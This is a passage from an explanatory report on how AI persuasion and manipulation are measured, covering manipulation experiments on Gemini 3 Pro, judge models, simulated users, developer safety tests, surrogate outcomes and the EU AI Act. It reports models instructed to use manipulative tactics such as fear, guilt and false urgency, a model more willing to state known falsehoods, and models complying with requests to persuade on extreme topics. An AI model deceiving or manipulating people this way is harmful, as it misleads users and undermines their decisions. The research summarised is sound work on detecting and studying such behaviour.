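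Recording a single yes-or-no choice, such as whether someone signs a petition, can also miss an effect. It doesn't capture a shift from firm refusal to hesitation, or a person who says no to the pop-up but signs a week later. It also can't show an effect on anyone who signed the petition before joining the study.

The order of the tasks can also matter. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 methods of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The most effective method for each outcome raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points, support for climate policy by 2.6 and willingness to share information on social media by 12.1. For the fourth outcome, participants could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number task, and each page paid for a real tree. No method increased the number of trees, and several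 reduced it.

The methods that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, so participants may have run out of time or patience. The reduction is therefore weak evidence that persuasion stops working when action takes effort. After adjusting for completion time, the researchers found that five of the methods increased tree planting. This analysis was exploratory, and people who spend longer on a task may differ in other ways, so it doesn't prove that the methods work, but it does show that the outcome could have been measuring tiredness. The AI experiments are better protected against this problem, because their control groups also had a conversation before deciding whether to act.

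The other three results should also be interpreted carefully. Sharing was a yes-or-no choice, whereas belief was an average rating that already stood at about 86 out of 100, so it had much less room to rise. The figures of 12.1 for sharing and 2.3 for belief therefore don't show that willingness to share is five times as easy to change as belief.

### When compliance is harmless

A signature or donation shows that an AI got someone to act, but that is not in itself a harm. In the donation study, the AI increased donations to Save the Children, and the climate experiment funded 333,333 trees. If accurate facts persuade someone to support a cause they care about, and they are still glad the next day that they did, the AI may have benefited them.

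To tell persuasion from manipulation, researchers need to record more than actions such as signing or donating. They could also check whether the AI's claims were true. Participants' impressions are a poor substitute for that check. In the opinion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their conversation partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

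Regret would be another useful measure. The chatbots in the petition experiments had instructions to hide their purpose, and the researchers explained the study to participants afterwards. At that point, a study could let people withdraw their signature or donation and count how many did. The count would probably understate regret, because some people would leave things as they were out of embarrassment or to save time.

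The results also can't be applied directly to fraud. Participants gave a small sum to a well-known charity through a university study, whereas a criminal has to obtain larger sums for a recipient the victim has no reason to trust. An AI that raises an extra 21p for Save the Children might raise almost nothing for an unknown charity, or it might do well given weeks to build trust. A ten-minute conversation about a £1 bonus can't show which would happen.

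## Counting a model's manipulative attempts

Persuasion experiments need hundreds or thousands of people, and ethical rules limit what researchers can let a model do to them. A developer that wants to test a model before release needs a quicker, cheaper and safer method. It can measure the model's propensity to manipulate, or how often it tries, without testing whether its tactics work. Measuring efficacy, the effect on beliefs and actions, still requires people.

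Testers can measure propensity with a judge model, a language model that is given definitions and examples of each tactic and labels the responses in a transcript that contain one. They can also replace the person in the conversation with a simulated user, a language model playing a role. This lets them produce and label thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone, and instruct the tested model to behave in ways that would be unacceptable with real participants.

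A model can have high efficacy and low propensity if it changes minds with accurate facts, or the reverse if it often tries to manipulate people and usually fails. Akbulut and colleagues, who measured both in a Google DeepMind study, argue that failed attempts also do harm, because manipulation as they define it deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and trying to do that wrongs the person.

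### More tactics, similar results

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants read information cards. The others discussed the subject with the model for at least five exchanges. The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering money into a risky fund. For half of the people who talked to it, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and for the other half they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

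A judge model checked the responses in the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, sowing doubt about the person's own perception, and sowing doubt about the people and institutions around them. The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses when the tested model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it wasn't.

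The published counts for the policy experiments give these rates:

| | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses containing a tactic | Not measured | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Belief reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The rate of manipulative tactics more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, yet none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two AI conditions. This is good evidence that a propensity score can't replace a measure of efficacy, but weaker evidence that the tactics add nothing. A rough 95% interval for the instruction's effect on reversed beliefs runs from a decrease of 3 percentage points to an increase of 9, so a gain large enough to matter is still possible.

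Counting by response also makes the tactics seem rarer than they were for participants. The 8.8% is a share of responses, and each person received at least five. If tactics occurred independently, 37% of people would have encountered at least one tactic over five responses, compared with 84% when the model had instructions to manipulate. The true shares are probably lower because tactics tend to cluster in particular conversations. A rate per conversation would still be easier to compare with outcomes that the study records once per person.

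### The verdict depends on the outcome

In the table below, "yes" means that both AI conditions had a significantly higher rate than the cards.

| | Belief strengthened | Belief reversed | Agreed in principle | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Health | No, and lower with a goal only | Only when told to manipulate | No | No |

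Judged by the money column alone, the model appears able to influence investors but not voters. Judged by agreement in principle (signing a petition, or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser), it appears able to influence voters but not investors. Judged by reversed beliefs, it had some effect in all three domains.

Some of these contrasts are fragile. In the policy experiments, the AI given only a goal had an odds ratio of 1.25 for both signing the petition and giving money. The petition result is significant (interval 1.06 to 1.48), but the donation result isn't (0.98 to 1.58), because fewer people gave money and the interval is therefore wider. Across the two AI conditions combined, 14.6% of people gave money, compared with 12.1% of those who read cards (p of about 0.03 before any correction for multiple tests). The "no" in the donation cell means the evidence fell short of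 a threshold, and the AI may well have increased donations.

The belief measures also have very different thresholds. A belief counted as strengthened only if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so a move from 60 to 79 didn't qualify. Any move across the midpoint counted as a reversal, even one from 49 to 51. A model that shifts everyone's beliefs slightly will therefore produce some reversals but hardly any strengthened beliefs.

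The actions don't measure the same thing in each domain either. In the policy experiments, participants saw a petition that matched their own final view, and their signature counted only if that view also matched the model's goal. Winning people over therefore raised the signing rate even if they were no more willing to sign. Assuming that everyone who started undecided or on the model's side ended on its side, about 69% of the card group and 77% of the goal-only group finished there. If people on the model's side were equally willing to sign in both groups, that difference alone would raise signing from 34% to about 37%, most of the way to the observed 39%. Because this outcome depends so closely on opinion, it can't be used to test the earlier petition experiments' finding that effects on attitudes and behaviour didn't correlate.

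In finance, participants could stake a small extra bonus on their final choice of investments. The paper's definition of success doesn't require that choice to be the one the model argued for. Someone who ignored the model's advice but enjoyed discussing investments could therefore count as a success.

### Invented charities, funds and supplements

The policies were real, but Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities, investment funds and health supplements. The researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look up the charities. No money was really invested. Afterwards, participants saw a video and text explaining the deception, and had to pass a quiz on it.

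Because the products are invented, participants have no existing loyalty to either supplement, and a misleading sales pitch can't leave them wanting to buy a real product. But their preference between two unfamiliar supplements is only minutes old when the model starts to argue against it. That preference should be easier to reverse than a view on facial recognition or private schools, so a reversal in finance or health means less than one in policy.

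The effect on actions could be smaller or larger outside the study. People could search for reviews or ask a friend, which would protect some of them. But a manipulator working for a trusted organization might get more money than one working for an unknown charity, which has no reputation to draw on.

### A control group that reads persuasive cards

In the policy experiments, all six of the control group's cards supported the assigned position. In finance and health, three cards praised one option and three criticised the other. An odds ratio of 1 therefore means the AI was about as persuasive as the cards, which may themselves have been very persuasive.

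This matters most for the comparison between health and finance:

| Belief strengthened | Cards | AI told to manipulate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Health | 58% | 59% | 1.04 |

The paper describes the model as highly effective in finance and least effective in health. Yet the share of people who strengthened their belief after talking to the model was larger in health than in finance. The odds ratio for health is low because the cards there strengthened people's belief almost exactly as often as the model did. The researchers point out that the health cards appeared as reviews from other users, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

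If a neutral text had led 10% of people in each domain to strengthen their belief (an invented figure), the odds ratios would be about 9 in finance and 13 in health, reversing the ranking. Nobody knows the real figures, because the study had no neutral group. Its comparison is useful to a company deciding whether to replace a persuasive leaflet with a chatbot, but it can understate a chatbot's effect on people whom nobody would otherwise have tried to persuade.

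The chatbot may still have performed worse in health than in the other domains. Participants rated it as more repetitive, less knowledgeable and less helpful, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health topics made it follow its instructions too rigidly. Adding a fourth group with neutral cards would show how much of the low odds ratio came from a weaker chatbot and how much from effective cards.

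Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. But the researchers pooled the conditions for these tests, so the results show that people in India gave different answers, which may have little to do with AI. Participants in India also discussed different policies. To show that the AI's effect varies by country, a study would have to compare the difference between the AI and card conditions across countries.

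### Why correlations can't show which tactics work

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people exposed to each tactic were more likely to change their beliefs. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning an out-group and raising doubt about the person's surroundings were associated with more. No tactic correlated significantly with what people did.

It would be a mistake to conclude that frightening people makes them harder to persuade. The model chose its tactics in response to what each person wrote, so it may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. Here is an invented example in which fear has no effect at all:

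| | Easy to persuade | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Met an appeal to fear | 20 | 60 |
| Changed their mind, with or without fear | 60% | 20% |

The model appealed to fear with 80 people, and 24 of them changed their minds (30%). Of the 120 people it didn't use fear on, 56 changed their minds (47%). Fear looks counterproductive only because the model used it mostly on stubborn people. A useless tactic could likewise look effective if the model used it mainly on people who were already agreeing.

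The instruction to manipulate doesn't have this flaw, because the researchers assigned it at random. But it changed the use of several tactics at once. If blaming an out-group won some people over and appeals to guilt put others off, the effects could cancel out. Researchers could separate these effects by randomly assigning one permitted tactic to each conversation, though they would need many more participants.

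### How reliable the judge is

The accuracy of a propensity figure depends on the labels used to calculate it. On a set of clear examples labelled by outside experts, the judge model was right 95% of the time. On a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Because that set left out the obvious negatives, the 57% figure exaggerates how often the judge errs on ordinary text, but it does show that the judge and the human raters often disagreed about borderline cases.

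When experts labelled a small number of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement with ordinary human raters was −0.046. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge captures something more stable than lay opinion. It may, but 0.15 is very low, and a simpler explanation is that people don't share a clear idea of where a strong argument becomes manipulative. The judge also needs the relevant facts, because the study's definition of an appeal to fear includes exaggerating a real danger, and an accurate warning can sound just as frightening.

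Like false clicks, false labels distort low rates the most. The judge's scores on the clear examples imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 5% of the responses that contained no tactic. At that rate, about half of the 8.8% flagged without the instruction to manipulate would be errors. The true rates would be nearer 5% without the instruction and 29% with it, so the instruction would have raised the use of tactics about sixfold instead of threefold. The judge probably made fewer errors than that on ordinary text, since it flagged only 1.9% of responses in simulated conversations where the model just had to help someone reach a decision.

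Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity only in the policy conversations, because they had validated the judge only on that subject. The experiments therefore can't show whether the model's stronger results in finance came with more or less manipulation.

### Simulated people respond differently

The same study also compared real and simulated users. In policy conversations with simulated people, the judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of responses when the model was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only a goal. Both are more than twice the corresponding rates with real people.

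The researchers attribute the increase to differences in how real and simulated people interact with the model. The simulated users had instructions about how expert and resistant to be, and a user who argues back may provoke more pressure. The researchers could also prompt the model to behave more adversarially when no real person would read its output. Either way, a developer that reported only the simulated figures would make the model look much more manipulative than it was with real people.

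Simulated people can be even less reliable as a measure of success. *From Synthetic to Human* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested chatbots and fixed texts meant to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour on three groups of about 1,200: real people, language models given the real participants' traits, and language models playing invented people. In the detailed results in the preprint, *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, real people moved by 1.7% of the scale on a measure of sustainable consumption, the simulated copies of them by 13.9% and the invented people by 24.6%.

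Another result shows that the simulation was flawed. The questionnaire asked how much single-use plastic people used, which a five-round conversation could hardly have changed. Real people gave almost the same answer before and after the conversation. The answers from the two simulated groups moved by between a sixth and a fifth of the scale, as if the models were giving whatever answer would now look best.

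The researchers used 15,000 simulated participants to choose the four most promising persuasion strategies out of seven. Those strategies had almost no effect on real people, except for a small effect on intentions when a personalised chatbot asked people to imagine their future selves. Similarly, a developer that relies on simulated participants could spend its effort guarding against tactics that work mainly on language models.

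More recent work shows that better models haven't removed the problem. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, of which 793 ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and a second model classified both the real message and the simulated one. The real and simulated messages were similar for customers who eventually paid. For customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated customers instead kept weighing up the purchase.

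Simulated customers were too easily persuaded, which would make a pushy sales agent look more effective than it is. After a sales pitch, 75% of them were considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real customers. Telling the simulator it could lose interest made it more resistant on average, but it still didn't lose interest in the right places. It became too reluctant when playing people who had gone on to buy.

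Simulated people aren't always too agreeable, though. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated replies with real ones in logs of ChatGPT conversations. Real users pushed back 20.5% of the time after the assistant challenged a view they had stated, and 8.2% of the time after it agreed with them. A simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It mainly objected to claims that were judged wrong, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Tests that use such a simulator would tend to underestimate how well false claims work on people who don't check them. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to the real pattern, so testers have to check each simulator separately. Language models labelled all the reactions, so labelling errors may account for part of the gap between simulated and real users.

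In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments, and had six models play each person. When told a person's starting view, five of the six models showed no overall lean in either direction. But the models made many small changes, whereas real people more often kept their view and moved further when they did change it. A simulation like that could match the average shift and still miscount the people who changed sides.

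The errors in these studies have no common size or direction, so developers can't correct a simulated result by dividing it by a standard factor. They would need to run the same test on real people often enough to learn how far off their simulator is. Simulations are safer to use for finding examples of bad behaviour, since a threatening message is worth fixing whether the recipient was real or simulated.

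### What developers test now

The large developers measure different things under similar names. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still listed manipulation alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

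That definition concerns efficacy, so a count of tactics can't show whether a model has reached the level. Google's approach does measure efficacy. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the level as exploratory and says it bases its manipulation tests, including those on Gemini 3 Pro, on experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues. But someone still has to decide which outcome counts, because a threshold based on money committed in health would lead to a very different conclusion from one based on beliefs in finance.

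Anthropic tests whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a page of notes on the test, the model works with simulated social media platforms and has to deal with moderators and opponents. One scenario is a campaign to discourage people from voting. The test measures capability rather than propensity. Anthropic wants to know what the model could do, not how often it would refuse, so it uses a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. The test also covers a danger that Akbulut and colleagues left out, since they studied only a model that talks to its target directly.

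Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored in the range linked to the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test's targets are simulated and the test appears saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models. The evidence on simulated people justifies this caution, but the company still doesn't know whether the model reached the threshold, which the test was supposed to determine. A more difficult simulation wouldn't fix the problem of simulated targets.

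The same card contains a result closer to propensity. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow instructions to state something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. Such a small lie might never appear in a test of influence campaigns, but it could matter to a user who trusts the model's advice.

OpenAI used to give persuasion its own risk rating. ConductAtlas' *Persuasion and Influence Operations Risk* reports that the company rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement under the company's safety framework, but not persuasion. OpenAI may still test for manipulation in other ways, but readers can't compare the two models' persuasion risk on a common scale. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), by contrast, includes harmful manipulation among the dangerous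 capabilities it assesses.

In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, outside researchers Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models from several companies to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse, and counted how often the models tried. The GPT and Claude models they tested almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A count of attempts is the right measure for topics like these, because a developer should want the model to refuse even if its arguments would convince nobody. The count doesn't show how persuasive Gemini's attempts were, or whether a GPT or Claude model would manipulate someone over an ordinary purchase.

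## When an earlier measure can stand in for harm

Opens, clicks, opinion ratings and counts of manipulative tactics all come before any harm. A researcher who uses one of them to judge how much harm a message or model would do is using a surrogate measure, an earlier and easier outcome that stands in for the one that matters. Medical researchers have argued about surrogates for decades, because trials that measure deaths are slow and expensive, while scans and blood tests can produce results in weeks.

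### Prentice's condition

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do to replace the final outcome in a trial. According to *Informed decision-making*, a review of methods for judging surrogates, he required that a test for an effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the final outcome. For that, the surrogate has to capture everything the treatment does to the final outcome:

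P(final outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(final outcome | surrogate)

Prentice's condition is that once we know a person's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict their final outcome. (He wrote this for the rate at which events occur over time, but the idea is the same.) The surrogate must also predict the final outcome, and a treatment that changes the surrogate must change the average risk of the final outcome.

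To see why the condition works, suppose a warning on suspicious emails doesn't change the click rate. Suppose it also doesn't change the chance of losing money, either among people who click or among people who don't. Then the warning can't have changed the number of losses, and a study that measured only clicks would have reached the right answer.

The condition is very hard to establish in practice. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, turns it into four tests. The treatment must significantly improve the final outcome, it must significantly improve the surrogate, the two must be correlated, and the effect on the final outcome must stop being significant after adjusting for the surrogate. The first test requires researchers to measure the final outcome before they can trust the surrogate. The last is too easy to pass in a small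 trial, where an effect can lose its significance just because there are few patients.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for planning medical trials, describes his criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. The criteria are still worth applying to phishing and persuasion studies because they show where a surrogate is likely to fail.

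### The heart drugs in CAST

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains why drugs that suppressed these beats seemed likely to save lives. An extra beat comes before the heart has filled, so the heart pumps too little blood, and extra beats can also develop into a chaotic and often fatal rhythm.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that reasoning. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* lists the three drugs it compared with a placebo as encainide, flecainide and moricizine. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the results for the first two. Of 1,498 patients with frequent extra heartbeats, 755 took one of those two drugs and 743 took the placebo. The researchers stopped this comparison after an average of ten months because patients on the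 drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). They were also 3.6 times as likely to die from a disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but that alone should not have caused extra deaths, so they must also have affected the heart in some other way. In Prentice's terms, a patient's extra beats didn't capture the whole effect of the treatment. Researchers who measured only extra beats would have recommended drugs that increased deaths.

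The same review warns against applying this result too broadly. CAST enrolled a narrowly defined, high-risk group, and doctors later applied its findings to other heart conditions without direct evidence. A surrogate that fails for one treatment and one group of patients may work for others. Similarly, a click rate that fails as a stand-in for harm in one setting may work in another.

### Clicks as a surrogate for losses

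Whether clicks can stand in for losses depends on what the study compares. For example, a spam filter that deleted a random half of all phishing emails would halve the clicks without changing who clicks or what they do next, so it should halve the losses too. But a password manager can prevent losses without preventing any clicks.

Researchers can check part of the condition by comparing conversion rates between groups. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, about 44% of the people who clicked on an email entered data, whether GPT-4 or a human wrote it. Clicks were therefore a good surrogate for submissions when comparing GPT-4 with human writers, but a poor one when comparing lures, because the share of clickers who entered data ranged from 23% to 50% across lures.

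Clicks were also an inadequate stand-in for dangerous actions in the training experiment by Lain and colleagues, where the conversion rate from clicks to dangerous actions was 70% without the training page and 76% with it. Even equal conversion rates wouldn't prove that clicks can stand in for financial loss, because these figures only cover events up to the submission or the dangerous action.

In this invented example, an intervention lowers clicks but raises losses. A company has 800 cautious employees and 200 trusting ones. When a phishing email arrives, some of the cautious employees click to inspect the page. They never enter a password, and several of them report it. Of those who click, only the trusting employees enter passwords, and they keep doing so until the security team blocks the page.

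The company then runs a course that teaches people to delete anything suspicious without opening the link. The trusting employees see nothing suspicious in the email, so they behave as before. The cautious ones follow the advice, so the security team gets fewer reports and takes longer to block the page.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious employees who click | 100 | 20 |
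| Cautious employees who report the page | 30 | 6 |
| Trusting employees who click | 40 | 40 |
| Passwords entered before the page is blocked | 10 | 16 |
| Thefts, if half the passwords lead to one | 5 | 8 |

The click rate falls from 14% to 6%, which looks like a success, but thefts rise by 60% because the share of clickers who suffer a theft rises from 3.6% to 13.3%. Predicting someone's risk therefore requires knowing whether the company has run the course as well as whether the person clicked.

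Even if reporting had stayed the same, the click rate would have been uninformative about theft because the course deterred only cautious people from clicking. The company would have had 80 fewer clicks after the course but the same five thefts as before. The actual increase in thefts came from the drop in reporting.

Principal stratification, a newer approach, makes this problem easier to see by comparing what would happen to the same people with and without the treatment. One requirement, according to *SPIRIT-Surrogate*, is that the treatment can affect the final outcome only in people whose surrogate it has also affected. In the example, the course changed the behaviour of 80 cautious clickers who would have lost nothing, and the three extra thefts hit trusting employees who clicked either way. It is therefore useful to ask of any training study who stopped clicking and whether those people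 were ever likely to lose anything.

### Opinion change as a surrogate for harm

Opinion change is a weaker surrogate than a click, because people can act without first changing their opinion, as the petition experiments tentatively suggest. If a chatbot can get someone to sign a petition without changing their mind, measuring their opinion won't capture the chatbot's full effect.

The condition may also fail when researchers compare AI with people. Carrillo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found AI communicators about as persuasive as humans overall, but weaker at changing people's intentions than their perceptions and attitudes. The same shift in opinion could therefore lead to fewer actions after talking to an AI than after talking to a person. Carrillo and colleagues' own study asked participants how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity. The answers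 are a surrogate for actual giving, and if the concern were fraud, giving would itself be only a surrogate for harm.

Even if people's opinions perfectly predicted their actions, opinion scores alone couldn't stand in for harm, because the same action can be good or bad for the person. Suppose two chatbots each raise people's opinion of a food supplement by 10 points, and 20 people in each group buy it. One chatbot described the side effects accurately, so people with a relevant illness didn't buy it. The other hid the side effects, and five of its buyers fell ill.

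Sometimes the change in opinion is itself the harm. If the concern is that people will believe something false about an election, a study can measure that belief without having to justify it as a surrogate. The belief measure becomes a surrogate only when a researcher uses it to draw conclusions about a later outcome, such as lost votes or violence.

### Why researchers still choose early outcomes

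The strongest practical reason is sample size. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Rates in the two groups | People needed per group | Expected events in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 43 and 22 |
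| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |

In every row, the intervention halves the rate. The number of events needed hardly changes, but when losses are rare, a study needs a huge number of people to observe that many. With 430 people in each group and loss rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a study would have about an even chance of seeing no losses.

A study would usually need even more people to estimate the average amount lost than to estimate how often a loss occurs, because a few very large losses make up most of the total.

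Harm can also appear too late for a study to measure. In the phishing study by Oest and colleagues, fraud came five days after the visit on average, but a romance scam can take months, and a harmful health decision can take years to show its effects. A developer that wants to test a model before release can't wait that long, and may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. Researchers also can't ethically let participants be robbed in order to measure harm.

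These are good reasons to measure something early, but they don't make clicks the right choice. A study with a few thousand people in each group can often measure submissions, reports and the timing of those reports. These measures would have exposed the problem with the invented training course.

### What happened after people took AI advice

A few studies have checked how people were doing some time after a conversation with an AI. The most useful is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers asked 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly assigned control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered another survey.

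| | Personal advice | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the chatbot's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Well-being right after the chat, compared with hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | – |
| Well-being two to three weeks later, compared with hobbies | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) | – |

The well-being score combines ten questionnaires on mood, health and satisfaction. If the study had recorded only whether people followed the advice, the chatbot would have looked very influential, and a developer might have claimed it was helping people. If the study had ended with the first-day survey, personal advice would have looked slightly harmful. By the follow-up, there was no detectable difference.

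People who followed the advice reported better well-being at follow-up than people who didn't, by 0.11, but the gap was larger in the hobbies group, at 0.17. As Luettgau and colleagues note, motivated people may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better later, so the gap doesn't show that following the advice helped.

Their result is also weaker evidence against the advice than it appears. Talking about a personal problem raised the share who followed advice by only 16 percentage points. Even if following it caused the full 0.11 improvement, the average for the whole group would rise by only 0.16 × 0.11, or about 0.02, which is well inside the interval from −0.07 to 0.04. The advice could therefore still help the people who follow it, even though the trial shows that one such conversation does little for average well-being compared with a chat about hobbies.

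Comparing two versions of the chatbot shows how Prentice's condition can fail. Giving the model personal information about the user raised advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7% and well-being at follow-up by 0.05. By the same calculation, the extra advice-following would account for less than 0.005 of that increase. If the estimates are right, personalisation improved well-being almost entirely in some other way, perhaps by making people feel understood. Advice-following would then be a poor surrogate for well-being, even though both went up.

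Averages can hide harm to a few people, so the researchers also used short tests for depression and anxiety. In each condition, roughly 6% to 8% of people moved into the range that suggests a clinical problem. The rates were much the same in the control group, whose members chatted about hobbies, so they are not evidence that AI advice made people ill. However, if the nine groups in the trial were of equal size, the control group had only about 250 people, and the study could have missed a difference of about 3 percentage points.

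The trial also provides little evidence about the effects of bad advice. A filter replaced any reply it flagged as harmful before the participant saw it. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. Participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Even when a judge model rated the stakes as high, more than 60% said they had followed the advice, which suggests that people wouldn't reliably ignore the riskiest suggestions.

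Other studies have found an early benefit that didn't last or that nobody has followed up. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that tried to build a relationship with the user to AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking version made people feel about 2.5 points more positive in the moment, but this gain shrank over repeated conversations and didn't lead to better psychological or social health. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) also found that well-being improved in the moment, but leaves open whether the improvement lasts.

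*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied relationship advice over five days with 992 people. Repeated use explained most of the change in how close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it, more than whether the AI had personal information about them. The study mainly measured attitudes and what people disclosed, so it can't show whether anyone's relationships improved. The researchers planned for 380 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take about 6,300 in each group, so even a longer version of this study could miss a small change in people's lives.

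Another problem with following people for longer is that many may not respond. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 (37%) answered. If 10% of those 439 had come to serious harm (an invented figure), that would be 44 people. The share harmed in the whole group could then be anywhere from 4% to 67%, depending on what happened to the 743 who didn't answer.

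The researchers statistically corrected for differences between people who returned and people who didn't, which is better than ignoring the missing answers. But the correction depends on assumptions about why people left, and the people doing worst may be the hardest to reach. The study also had no random assignment, so it can't establish that using AI companions caused the lower well-being the researchers reported.

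### "Significant harm" in law and in experiments

European law requires much more than an experiment can show. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, and *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* lists four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. Someone must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

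Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and whether it is significant depends on its severity and context, according to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* by the law firm Arthur Cox. *Recital 29* of the EU AI Act, published by the European Commission, includes harms that build up over time and doesn't require intent to cause harm. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes among its examples chatbots that encourage users to harm themselves.

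The manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues put far less at stake. In the policy experiments, a British participant could give up a bonus of at most £3. The researchers set their threshold below significant harm, mainly for ethical reasons but also because small harms to individuals could add up to large ones across a society.

The experiments' measures are still relevant to parts of the legal test. A count of manipulative tactics is evidence about the techniques a system uses. A comparison with a control group is evidence about whether people made decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made. The comparison is weaker evidence that the system impaired their ability to decide, since accurate information also changes decisions and the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. The experiments provide almost no direct evidence on significant harm.

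The law covers harm that is "reasonably likely" as well as harm that has already happened. An experiment could therefore support a case if other evidence showed what usually follows from the behaviour it measured. For example, if a chatbot made people much more willing to stop taking a prescribed medicine, a regulator could combine that result with medical evidence about what happens to patients who stop. There is no similar evidence about what follows from a £3 donation.

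Nobody knows yet how demanding regulators will be. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the bans became enforceable in August 2025, but that no authority had announced any action under them about a year after they first applied. The Forum also considers the threshold high and partly subjective. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, so these conditions are worth checking against the current text.

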